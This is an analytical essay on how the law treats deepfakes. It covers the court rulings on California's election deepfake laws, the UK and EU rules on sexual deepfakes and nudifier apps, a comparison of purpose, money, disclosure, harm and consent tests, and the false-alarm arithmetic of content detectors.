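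Christopher Kohls's parody of Harris had sped up the laws' passage. After Elon Musk shared it, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which lawyers for the laws' challengers filed on appeal. Newsom signed both bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares political posts, later joined the case against AB 2839.

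### What AB 2839 prohibited

The table lists the law's elements. Most of the wording comes from *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The mental state and the time window come from the Attorney General of California's brief defending the law, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025).

| Element | What the law required |
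|---|---|
| Mental state | Distributing the material "knowingly" and "with malice", meaning with knowledge that it is false or reckless disregard for the truth |
| Appearance | Digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" |
| Subject | A candidate, elections official or elected official doing or saying something they did not, or voting equipment shown in a materially false way |
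| Likely harm (candidates) | "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate" |
| Likely harm (officials and equipment) | "reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome" of an election |
| Window | 120 days before any California election, and 60 days after it for fakes of elections officials or equipment |
| Who could sue | Anyone who saw or heard the material, candidates, campaign committees and elections officials |
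| Who could be liable | The distributor and anyone who knowingly republished the material |
| Satire | Exempt if it carried the notice "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" |

"Malice" here is a term from libel law and doesn't mean spite. The malice requirement protects people who share a fake because they believe it, but not satirists, who know their clips are fake. Minnesota's law requires an aim to injure a candidate or influence the result. Under AB 2839, the distributor's aims didn't matter, so whether a comedian's sketch of a candidate quitting the race was lawful depended on how real it looked and how it would probably affect the candidate.

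### Who counts as a reasonable person

California argued that the reasonable-person test allowed nearly all satire, because no reasonable viewer would believe a clip with Donald Trump's face on Superman's body or one in which Newsom takes the first step on the moon. The state took the idea from libel cases, in which courts ask what a reasonable reader would think, so a joke is not libel just because a few gullible people believe it.

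Mendez answered that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. California had also weakened its argument in 2024 by telling the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video as genuine. But part of the ruling makes the law look broader than it was. Mendez wrote that content need only "falsely appear ... authentic" in some respect to break the law, leaving out the words "to a reasonable person to be an", on which California's defence depended. The omission may be a slip, since he quotes the full definition elsewhere, but it matters because the passage is about whether the law covers parody.

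The full wording would not have settled every case either. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. A federal appeals court later applied Minnesota's similar definition and treated labelled and unlabelled copies of the same video differently.

The test also has to be applied to each clip separately. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July 2026 ad showing Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses Xavier Becerra as the next governor. No reasonable viewer would think the machine is real. But if the faces are realistic enough, someone could cut out ten seconds of the two men talking and pass it off as a leaked recording.

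### Fakes that hurt and fakes that help

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 regulated speech by its content, since it applied only to certain election subjects, and so had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez also found that the law favoured some speakers. Candidates could post altered videos of themselves, and broadcasters could air altered material, if they added a disclaimer. Ordinary users had that option only if they were joking.

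It also favoured some viewpoints, because it made fakes that damaged a candidate unlawful but not fakes that flattered one. On this reading, a supporter could post an invented video of a candidate carrying a child out of a flood, but an opponent could not post one of the same candidate driving past.

California's statute might have covered fakes that help the candidate they depict. It referred to the prospects of "a candidate", without specifying the one in the video, and in a two-person race a fake that helps one candidate hurts the other. That reading also makes more sense of the exception for candidates who post labelled fakes of themselves, since few candidates would post fakes that make them look bad. But the state's own brief summarised the clause as covering harm to the candidate depicted.

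The viewpoint finding is awkward for any rule based on likely harm to candidates, because such a rule must treat damaging falsehoods more harshly than flattering ones. Libel law does the same, but Mendez answered that libel and fraud are old, narrow exceptions to free speech with limits that AB 2839 lacked. A libel plaintiff must be the person harmed, and a fraud plaintiff must have relied on the lie and lost something as a result. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let almost any viewer sue, which Mendez said allowed nearly anyone to act as a "censorship czar". Extending the ban to flattering fakes would remove the imbalance, but it would also restrict more speech, making the law harder to defend as narrow.

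### Predicting votes

Mendez also held that the law was too vague, objecting to its phrases about harm. He imagined an AI-generated satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might appeal to the candidate's base and improve their ratings, or it might offend voters with different views. Whether it is "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's prospects depends on who sees it, and the person posting it cannot know that in advance.

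California replied that people can easily tell whether they have altered a video and whether it shows a candidate. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a person can know a clip is fake and still have no idea whether it will lose a candidate votes.

Harm to a candidate's reputation is easier to judge than harm to their "electoral prospects", and juries in libel cases judge it regularly. But the vaguer phrase covers some of the worst fakes. A false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn could destroy their chances even if it does not damage their reputation, since withdrawing is not disgraceful. A law that mentioned only reputation would probably not cover it.

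### California's case against counter-speech

To pass strict scrutiny, California had to show that no less restrictive measure would have protected its elections. Mendez accepted that the state's interest was compelling and that deepfakes put elections at risk. He wrote that lawmakers had cited fakes that "have deceived voters", such as Steven Kramer's Biden robocalls. In its brief, the state had said only that the fakes "could have deceived" voters.

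California's main argument was that answering a deepfake does not work. It gave three reasons, citing an expert witness for the first two:

- They can spread faster than the truth, and often through encrypted messages and private groups where officials cannot see them.
- They are "sticky", meaning that they go on influencing people who know they are fake.
- Near polling day, voters may have no chance to learn the truth before they vote.

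The state concluded that the only effective remedy was to stop people from distributing the fakes. It also argued that libel suits were no substitute, since a fake video of a voting machine changing votes harms confidence in the election without defaming any candidate.

The evidence on stickiness has grown since then, including Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with a fake confession. There is less evidence that deepfakes change elections. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the challengers' expert Christopher Lucas told the court that studies found the effects on beliefs and attitudes small or statistically insignificant when compared with false text. The state's own expert conceded that research on the subject was limited. California also pointed to an online database of close to 1,000 political deepfakes, but that number doesn't measure how many voters were deceived. One example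 in its brief, a video of Trump kissing Musk's feet, probably fooled very few people.

Mendez listed several measures that the state could have tried before a ban:

- relying on existing law, such as suits for libel, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement;
- limiting the ban to lies that actually cause interference with voting, coercion or intimidation;
- limiting it to checkable facts about the time, date, place or manner of voting;
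- letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue;
- encouraging fact-checking and crowdsourced corrections, or paying for public education about AI.

The third suggestion is the most promising for rule-makers, because a false polling date can be checked without predicting harm. It would cover the part of the Connolly deepfake that announced the election was cancelled. It might not cover a clip that only falsely shows a candidate withdrawing, because that lie is about a person rather than about how to vote.

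His view of crowdsourced corrections seems optimistic. The challengers' expert John Ayers had testified that tools such as X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, already worked at scale. In Silverman and Mantzarlis's later sample of posts about the Iran war, X had not displayed most of the notes on AI fakes. But California had the burden of proving that the alternatives would fail, so it lost where the evidence was uncertain.

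### The 120 days

The state's best argument was about timing, but it does not justify the length of the window. If the danger is that nobody can correct a fake before people vote, a ban covering the last week or two would prevent most of it. Fact-checkers and the candidate have plenty of time to respond to a fake that appears four months before the election.

The 120-day window also applied before each election, so it could cover much more than 120 days in a year. In 2026 California held a statewide primary on 2 June and the general election on 3 November. By the law's terms, the ban on fakes of candidates would have run from 2 February to 2 June and again from 6 July to 3 November, about two-thirds of the year. The ban on fakes of elections officials, which lasted an extra 60 days after each election, would have run continuously from 2 February until the new year. Special and local elections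 could have filled the remaining gaps.

### Compulsory labels on parody

According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page, an earlier version of AB 2839 exempted satire altogether, and legislators coordinated with Newsom's office to replace the exemption with the labelling requirement. The institute represents Kohls, so its account of the change is not neutral.

California said that satirists hardly needed the label because most satire fell outside the law. It said the label gave extra protection in borderline cases and would not spoil a parody, since the audience has to recognise a parody to enjoy it. The state wanted the label in the video itself because titles get lost in sharing, as Kohls's did when Musk reposted the Harris video.

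Mendez thought the notice was compelled speech because satirists would feel forced to add it to avoid lawsuits. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The law also set a minimum size for the text, so the notice would have filled the screen on many videos.

That is obviously true of a notice that covers the whole picture but less obvious for a small one in the corner, and the ruling cites no evidence about how audiences react to labelled jokes. The state asked Mendez to strike only the size requirement and keep the rest of the clause. He refused, partly because a labelling rule left on its own would apply to jokes but not to serious attempts to deceive.

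A law requiring a modest label on all realistic election fakes, including comic ones, might do better in court. In his preliminary ruling in October 2024, Mendez suggested that labelling might be a less restrictive way to protect elections. Such a law would still face strict scrutiny under his 2025 ruling, which applied that standard to compulsory statements of fact outside advertising.

### How far the ruling reaches

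Mendez found AB 2839 unconstitutional on its face, but his order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from state enforcement. Another satirist would have to make the same arguments, and a different judge could reject them. The order binds state officials and people acting with them, so a rival candidate who sued independently might fall outside it, though the ruling would be a strong defence against the suit.

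California did not appeal, and other courts have since reached similar results. A federal judge blocked a comparable law in Hawaii in January 2026, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. In Montana, Judge Watters blocked enforcement of that state's law against a single committee in September. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political ads, so it too treated ads that hurt a candidate differently from ads that help one.

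### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 used a similar harm test but put the duty on websites and apps with at least a million users in California. They had to do three things:

1. Give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content, and answer each report within 36 hours.
2. Remove reported content that met the law's harm test within 72 hours, if it appeared in the 120 days before an election.
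3. Label other deceptive content, including similar material posted up to six months before an election, as "manipulated" and "not authentic".

A platform was responsible for content only if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the content met these conditions. Officials and candidates could ask a court to order a platform to comply, but nobody could claim damages. The law exempted satire without requiring a label, though it did not define satire.

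The platforms' difficulty was similar to Meta's, but they also faced a deadline and the threat of lawsuits. Alliance Defending Freedom counts at least 866 candidates in California for 2026, and a moderator who received a report about one of them would have had to find out what that candidate had really said. Rumble, a video platform that challenged the law, relies on human reviewers, and its users upload about 12,000 hours of video every day. The law penalised platforms for leaving up prohibited fakes but not for removing lawful jokes, so a cautious company would have removed anything doubtful.

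On 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law, and he never decided whether the law violated free speech. Section 230, a federal statute, forbids treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's content. Mendez reasoned that deciding what to take down is a publisher's job and that adding a label resembles editing. The duty to accept reports existed only to support the removal and labeling duties, so Section 230 overrode it too.

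X's Section 230 claim in Minnesota had failed because X could not show that it risked breaking a law that required intent. X did not face this problem in California because AB 2655 imposed requirements directly on platforms.

California makes two main arguments on appeal, according to the challengers' brief. First, it argues that AB 2655 did not force platforms to monitor their users, only to act on reports. This is somewhat persuasive, but the law also required platforms to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down, which involves some searching. Second, it argues that the law left platforms with no editorial choice about the banned content, so it could not have been regulating their choices as publishers. If that argument worked, a state could avoid Section 230 simply by giving platforms no choice about what to remove.

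California's appeal, filed on 19 September 2025, concerns only AB 2655. The state submitted its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 12 January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline of the case lists nothing later. California has agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 protects, but the agreement ends if the appeals court overturns the ruling. The challengers have also asked the appeals court to strike the law down under the First Amendment, so the court could still rule on the harm test.

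Section 230 leaves states free to pursue the people who post fakes, as AB 2839 did. Those people are often anonymous or abroad, while the platforms are easy to find. A state that wants platforms to remove election deepfakes would probably need Congress to change Section 230, unless the Ninth Circuit accepts California's arguments.

### Bans that presume harm

Other countries' rules do not require the prediction that Mendez found too vague. South Korea bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Brazil's ban comes from its Superior Electoral Court, which organises elections and hears disputes about them. These rules presume that a deepfake harms an election, so an enforcer does not have to show that a particular clip would cost a candidate votes.

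A flat ban gives people more certainty, because they need to know only whether a clip is a deepfake, whether it concerns the election and what the date is. Under AB 2839, somebody who wanted to post the open-borders video would have had to guess how different voters would react. Enforcers can also act quickly under a flat ban, because they don't need experts on voter behaviour. If the ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, nobody can complain that it protects politicians only from criticism.

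However, a flat ban can catch material that harms nobody. Unless it makes exceptions, it covers a clearly labelled sketch that every viewer understands, as well as a candidate who clones their own voice to give a speech in a language they don't speak or because illness has taken their voice. A harm test would allow all three. In the United States, a flat ban would probably do worse in court than AB 2839 did. Mendez objected that California punished speech before it had hurt anyone, and a ban without a harm element does so more often.

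Whether presuming harm is justified depends on how often election deepfakes are harmful. If most of them mislead voters, the presumption will rarely be wrong and will avoid many disputes over individual cases. If Lucas is right that their effects are usually small, most of what the ban stops will be harmless.

A fixed window also misses fakes posted outside it. The AI clip of Péter Magyar raging about robocalls appeared more than five months before Hungary's election, too early for a window of 90 or 120 days. Someone who knows the dates can post a fake the day before the ban starts and let it circulate. A law can reduce this problem by also covering people who share a fake during the window, as AB 2839 did, but it then punishes the sharers and may miss the person who made it.

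The certainty also depends on everyone knowing the election date. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office on 4 April 2025, and the country elected his successor on 3 June. A 90-day window counted back from that vote would have opened on 5 March, a month before the court's decision made the election necessary.

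## Sexual deepfakes: replacing intent with consent

Sexual deepfakes do harm even when nobody is fooled, so lawmakers can base rules on whether the person shown agreed, without working out how many people will believe the fake. Britain's law on intimate images began with an intent test and dropped it in stages, so it shows fairly clearly what lawmakers gain and lose by replacing intent with consent.

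### How Britain dropped the motive

The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of someone in it, but only if the person responsible intended to cause distress. 5KBW, a barristers' chambers, reports the view that this requirement did much to keep prosecutions low. That is plausible, because a man who posted intimate pictures of a former girlfriend could say, perhaps truthfully, that he was boasting to his friends, even though she was just as exposed whatever his motive.

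The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced that offence. Its section 188 added new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate photograph or film. The basic offence does not require any particular motive. Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK* notes that the law covers images that "appear to show" a person nude or partly nude, which includes deepfakes.

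| Conduct | In force | What the prosecutor must prove about the defendant's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a private sexual image | April 2015 to January 2024 | Intent to cause distress |
| Sharing an intimate image | Since 31 January 2024 | No reasonable belief in consent |
| Creating a fake one, government's first draft | Never | Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification |
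| Creating a fake one, as enacted | Since 6 February 2026 | Intentional creation, and no reasonable belief in consent |

Motive still affects the sentence. Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* describes more serious versions of the sharing offence, with a maximum of two years in prison, for people who share an image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation or for sexual gratification. A prosecutor who can't prove one of these motives can still bring the lesser charge.

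### Making an image and showing it to nobody

Parliament then had to decide what to do about people who make a sexual deepfake but don't share it. The government first proposed a purpose test. The amendment Lord Ponsonby moved in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have covered only people with one of the two motives in the table.

There is a respectable argument for that draft. An image that nobody else sees may never hurt the person it shows, and criminal law usually requires either an injury or a bad purpose. Without a motive requirement, the law also covers a student who tries an app out of curiosity and deletes the result, or a researcher who tests whether a company's filter works.

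A man who hides sexual deepfakes of a woman on his own computer can hardly intend to distress her if he expects she will never find out. The prosecutor would have to prove sexual gratification instead, and the man could reply that he was testing the software or that a friend had dared him. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* reports campaigners' argument that private images also do harm, because the mere existence of such an image is enough to make someone feel vulnerable and violated. If the wrong lies in using someone's body without permission, the motive matters much less.

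Parliament made consent the test in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that the adult consents. Asking someone else to make such an image is also an offence, whether or not it is made and wherever in the world the person asked is, which matters because many of the people who take these requests are abroad.

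The Act protects people who meant no harm in other ways:

- The image must look like a photograph or film, so a drawn caricature is not covered.
- Editing a real photograph is not an offence if the result shows nothing intimate, and no person, that the original did not.
- A court must look at all the circumstances when it decides whether a belief in consent was reasonable, including any steps the defendant took to check.
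- A defendant who proves a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty, and the government must publish a review of this defence within two years.

A person's reasons still count, but the defendant now has to prove a good excuse, whereas the draft required the prosecutor to prove a bad motive. The researcher testing a filter probably has a good excuse, although it may take a trial to establish it, and the curious student probably doesn't. Parliament accepted these consequences and kept the penalty low, at six months in prison for now, or a fine.

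The Act became law in June 2025, but the offence did not take effect until 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, were turning ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) attributes this to a loophole opened by updates to Grok's image-editing tools, and adds that the victims were often women and minors. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the controversy prompted the government to act, after critics had accused it of moving too slowly.

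### What a platform can know about consent

The person shown can testify in court that she did not agree, but a platform receives the file from a stranger and may never hear from her.

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* shows how this goes wrong. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it, and one told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. No human at Meta reviewed the video until the Board asked about it, and Meta then decided only to hide it from users under 18.

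Meta removes intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, but only if it has a sign that consent was missing. The signs it accepts are a vengeful context, for example in the caption, a report from an independent source such as the police or the media, and a report from the person depicted. Meta told the Board that it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video, and that a report from her would have been enough to remove it. A woman who leaves Instagram to escape this kind of abuse therefore loses the most practical way to stop it.

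The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and found that AI-generated sexualised impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It recommended that Meta add such impersonation to its list of signals and let users name friends or relatives who can report images on their behalf. It rejected labelling because sharing and viewing the images causes harm even when viewers are not fooled. Hiding the video from minors did not help either, since adults could still share it.

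Meta objects that it can't verify whether a third party speaks for the person shown, so false reports could lead it to remove images that consenting adults chose to share. The Board accepted in an earlier case that a presumption would sometimes cause this mistake. The presumption still seems right, because an adult who posted an AI picture of herself can say so on appeal, while a victim can't recall a video that her colleagues have already saved.

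The presumption works only once Meta knows that a clip is AI-generated and that the woman in it is a real person. In this case the poster had disclosed nothing, and Meta was not yet detecting AI metadata in videos at scale. The Board also conceded that if a poster discloses the use of AI and nothing in the caption or comments points to a real person, Meta may conclude that the woman is fictional. An abuser could therefore avoid the presumption by writing "AI model" under the clip and leaving out the woman's name. Reports from friends would be the main defence against that, and some members of the Board wanted Meta to accept them even from people the victim had not designated.

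### Forty-eight hours

Legislatures have begun to set deadlines for removal. According to the Oversight Board, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate imagery without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove such material within 48 hours of being notified. Britain also has a 48-hour limit, and India allows 24 hours.

Section 230, which defeated California's 72-hour rule for election deepfakes, is less of an obstacle here because Congress wrote the new duty itself. Complaints about sexual deepfakes are also easier to judge, because they depend on whether the image is intimate and whether the person agreed, not on how voters will react.

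A deadline gives platforms a reason to read reports like the ones Meta ignored. It also gives them a reason to remove anything doubtful, since checking a complaint takes time and a platform gains little by defending a stranger's post. Someone could get a picture removed by falsely claiming to be the person in it. The deadline also starts only when somebody complains, and by then the people whose opinion matters most to the victim may have seen the picture.

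### The EU's ban on the tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, bans "nudification" systems. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It began to apply on 2 December 2026 and grew out of the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

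Whether the ban turns on purpose, capability or missing safeguards depends on who is in the dock.

| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a system meant for this | Generating such material is the system's intended purpose |
| Provider of any other system | Such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
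| Deployer | The deployer uses the system for the purpose of generating such material |

A provider does not break the ban merely because its model can produce a nude. Nearly every good image model could, and the Regulation's preamble states that the ban should not stop companies from developing that ability. But they may not release a system that produces such images on request without adequate measures to prevent it. This rule covers a general chatbot like Grok, even if its maker built it for something else.

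The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued for much the same position in April. It wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, and worried that a broader ban would hurt open-source developers, who can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. The final text partly addresses this concern, because what counts as a reasonable corrective measure depends in part on how the provider released the system.

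Deployers break the ban only if they use a tool for the prohibited purpose, so a designer whose tool unexpectedly produces a nude has not broken it. The Act also exempts private use, so a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph falls under national criminal law instead.

Britain has its own offence covering these tools, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June. It applies to anyone who makes or supplies a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the thing was for that use, whatever the maker claims. A maker who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent has a defence, but must prove it. The maximum sentence is three years.

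### A box to tick

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still open to users in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) describes the audit, in which Mantzarlis and the researcher Benjamin Shultz uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman to each of the ten most popular sites. Eight removed items of clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only check was a box where users confirmed they had the necessary consent.

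The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the test did not produce an image of an identifiable person, but it showed that the sites had no way to tell her from a real one. A box ticked by the person uploading a photograph is, like a stated purpose, only the user's own claim, and it is just as easy to fake. The Regulation's preamble calls for more from tools meant for intimate images, which should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

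The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline by the ban's first day. That is too early to judge how well the ban will work, but the prospect of it led few operators to close.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for an unlabelled deepfake, but they mean little to an anonymous operator outside Europe. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification tools from spreading. Those companies are easier to find, and without them the tools would lose many customers. The Commission's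 draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Why consent does not transfer to politics

Consent works as the test for sexual deepfakes because the lack of it is itself the wrong. In most other rules on synthetic media, consent only stands in for a lack of malice or harm. The same image can be harmless between partners and abusive between strangers, depending only on whether the person shown agreed. She knows whether she did, and the defendant's state of mind matters only if he claims he believed she had consented.

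The rule also restricts public debate very little. A fabricated nude of a minister gives voters no information about the minister's conduct. Satirists can no longer use a photorealistic image of a naked president, which could be a political joke, but they can still draw the president naked. The EU's ban excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible" depictions of a body.

Politicians need this protection as much as anyone. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women members. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 members had their portrait or biography shown next to a link to a nudifier. Others turned up only in leftover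 search results.

A member of parliament can say whether she consented to a nude deepfake as easily as anyone else can. But if the same rule covered all realistic fakes, she could also forbid a clip that mocks her voting record, and Dan Patrick's opponent could have banned the "taxes" video by objecting to it. Such a rule would let politicians veto the kind of speech that courts in California and Montana protected.

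A consent test would also rely on the wrong person in elections, because a candidate's consent does not protect the voters a fake misleads. Even so, Minnesota's election law does not cover a fake if the candidate consented to it.

Consent is also an inadequate test for some images that have nothing to do with politics. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asked for views on abuse that existing British offences may miss, such as reposting an ordinary photograph of a woman from social media with degrading comments. The images need not be intimate or fake. A law against reposting any photograph without consent would criminalise most people who use social media, so the ministry's working definition depends on whether people use the images to "demean, degrade, humiliate" or otherwise cause harm. This makes purpose and effect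 relevant again, and a prosecutor would again have to deal with a man who claims he was only joking.

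## The same cases under every test

A consent test works for fake nudes but would let politicians veto satire. The other tests have blind spots too, and the easiest way to see them is to put the same clips through all five. These clips are invented:

- Warning call: the day before an election, a consultant uses a clone of a candidate's voice to telephone thousands of voters and tell them not to vote. The consultant, who paid for the calls, later says they were a warning about AI.
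- Stripped parody: a comedian posts a realistic, clearly labelled deepfake of a senator boasting about sleeping through votes. A fan crops out the label and reposts the clip, assuming that everyone knows the joke.
- War video: an account that earns a share of a platform's advertising income posts an unlabelled AI video of missiles hitting a real city. The owner wants views and doesn't care whether anybody believes it.
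- Councillor joke: a resident posts an unlabelled deepfake of a local councillor promising to sell the town park to a golf club. The resident's friends laugh, but many voters in the ward believe it.
- Crowd ad: to make its candidate look popular, a campaign pays for an ad in which the candidate addresses a packed stadium. AI generated the crowd, and the ad doesn't mention it.

The table applies each test in a simple form and assumes the enforcer knows all these facts. Any aim to deceive breaks the purpose test, and earning or seeking money from the clip breaks the money test. Likely harm here means the clip will probably mislead many people about something important or injure the person shown.

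| Clip | Purpose | Money | Disclosure | Likely harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning call | Breaks | Passes | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Stripped parody (the repost) | Passes | Passes | Breaks | Depends on the audience | Breaks |
| War video | Unclear | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | No answer |
| Councillor joke | Passes | Passes | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Crowd ad | Breaks | Passes | Breaks | Passes | Passes |

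An enforcer who blocked only clips that break every test would block none of these. One who blocked every clip that breaks at least one test would block all five, and also the comedian's labelled original, because the senator never agreed to it. Anyone combining the tests therefore has to decide which one prevails when their results conflict.

### Where the verdicts differ

The warning call is probably the most harmful of the five, yet it passes the money test because nobody profited. It fails the purpose test only because the table's version covers any aim to deceive. If a rule instead required an aim to keep people from voting, a jury that believed the consultant's explanation might acquit. Steven Kramer gave the same explanation. Anthropic avoids the question of motive by prohibiting automated calls to voters "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", which the consultant violates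 whatever the reason for the calls.

The fan who reposted the parody meant no harm, and the comedian followed the rules. The unlabelled copy still misleads strangers, and it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the missing label, since the EU's AI Act does not make people label clips they only pass on. The result of a harm test also changes as the clip spreads from the comedian's followers to strangers. A consent test gives the same answer for both audiences, but it treats the labelled and unlabelled copies alike.

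The consent test does not apply to the war video if it shows no identifiable person. The purpose test is hard to apply because the owner does not care whether viewers believe the clip. The money and disclosure tests both give clear answers, and X's rule for paid creators combines them. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) describes a video, shared thousands of times, of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem. Users had attached a correction, but the account was still eligible for payouts. X's rule was aimed at cases like this, but it would not apply to any of the other four clips.

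The resident meant the councillor clip as a joke, but it misled people, so a purpose test would allow it while the harm and consent tests would block it. Purpose and effect also conflicted in the Scottish case, where Meta relied on apparent comic intent. If the clip had shown the councillor saying something obviously absurd, the harm test would allow it because it would mislead no one, but the consent test would still block it.

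In the crowd ad, the campaign set out to deceive, but the deception is small and flatters a candidate who approved it. The people in the stadium don't exist, so no one else needed to consent. The ad would probably pass a harm test applied to one ad at a time. If every campaign did the same, though, voters could no longer learn anything about a candidate's support from pictures of crowds. The ad passes a money test only because the campaign earned nothing from it, and a rule that applied to buying advertisements would cover it.

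### What the enforcer can find out

Real enforcers know much less than the table assumes, and what they can learn depends on the test.

| Test | When the evidence exists | Who holds it | What it costs to fake | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Before posting, in messages and drafts | The maker and colleagues | Nothing for an excuse, a lot for months of messages | Lets liars through |
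| Money | From the first payment | The platform, ad seller or bank | Little, if a sponsor can pay elsewhere | Misses unpaid fakes |
| Disclosure | At posting | Everyone for a visible label, often only the toolmaker for a hidden mark | Almost nothing to strip a mark | Penalises forgetful users and misses stripped files |
| Likely harm | Partly at posting, mostly after the clip spreads | The platform, viewers and the person shown | A lot, since a less convincing clip does less harm | Acts too late or removes satire |
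| Consent | Before posting | The person shown | Nothing for a ticked box, more for a release that someone can check | Blocks satire and passes fakes the subject likes |

The errors a test tends to make also depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a purpose test, people who lie about their motive can escape conviction when the prosecutor must prove it was bad. If the accused must prove a good motive, as with Britain's "reasonable excuse" defence for making a sexual deepfake, honest people who kept no records are more at risk of conviction.

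Who should start a case depends partly on who has the evidence. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) argues that the law should rely on private parties when they naturally know who broke it, and on public enforcers when finding the offender takes effort. The councillor knows she never agreed to the clip, and if the resident posted it under a real name, she can complain or sue without an investigation. The people who receive the warning call cannot trace it, so a public agency has to.

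For the crowd ad, the campaign's own staff would know about a violation. Shavell suggests greater use of rewards for insiders who report violations, and notes the risk of false reports. An investigator could fairly easily check a report of an AI crowd against the production files, but could not so easily check a report that a colleague "meant to deceive".

### A million clips

Platforms that screen uploads face the same problem of false alarms as AI companies that filter requests. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 clips and 1% are malicious. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the malicious clips and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

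| | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Clips the detector flags | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Flags left after half the malicious ones pass as parody | 4,500 | 49,500 | 8% |

The detector flags 58,500 clips, and about 85% of them are innocent. It flags 90% of malicious clips and only 5% of innocent ones, but there are far more innocent clips. Reviewing all the flagged clips at one minute each would take 975 hours. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of innocent clips. If only one upload in a thousand were malicious and the detector still flagged 5% of innocent clips, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

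Many real systems are worse than this imaginary detector. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested AI models on posts in general, not just synthetic media. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random sample of posts. Given one type of worked example, Llama 4 flagged 49.2% and Gemma 3 flagged 55.1%. Even if both had caught every bad post, fewer than one in twenty of their flags would have been right. Gemini 3.5 did much better, flagging under 6%. Nearly all the models flagged more than 90% of the posts in a separate set that had been moderated, so missing bad posts was not the main difficulty.

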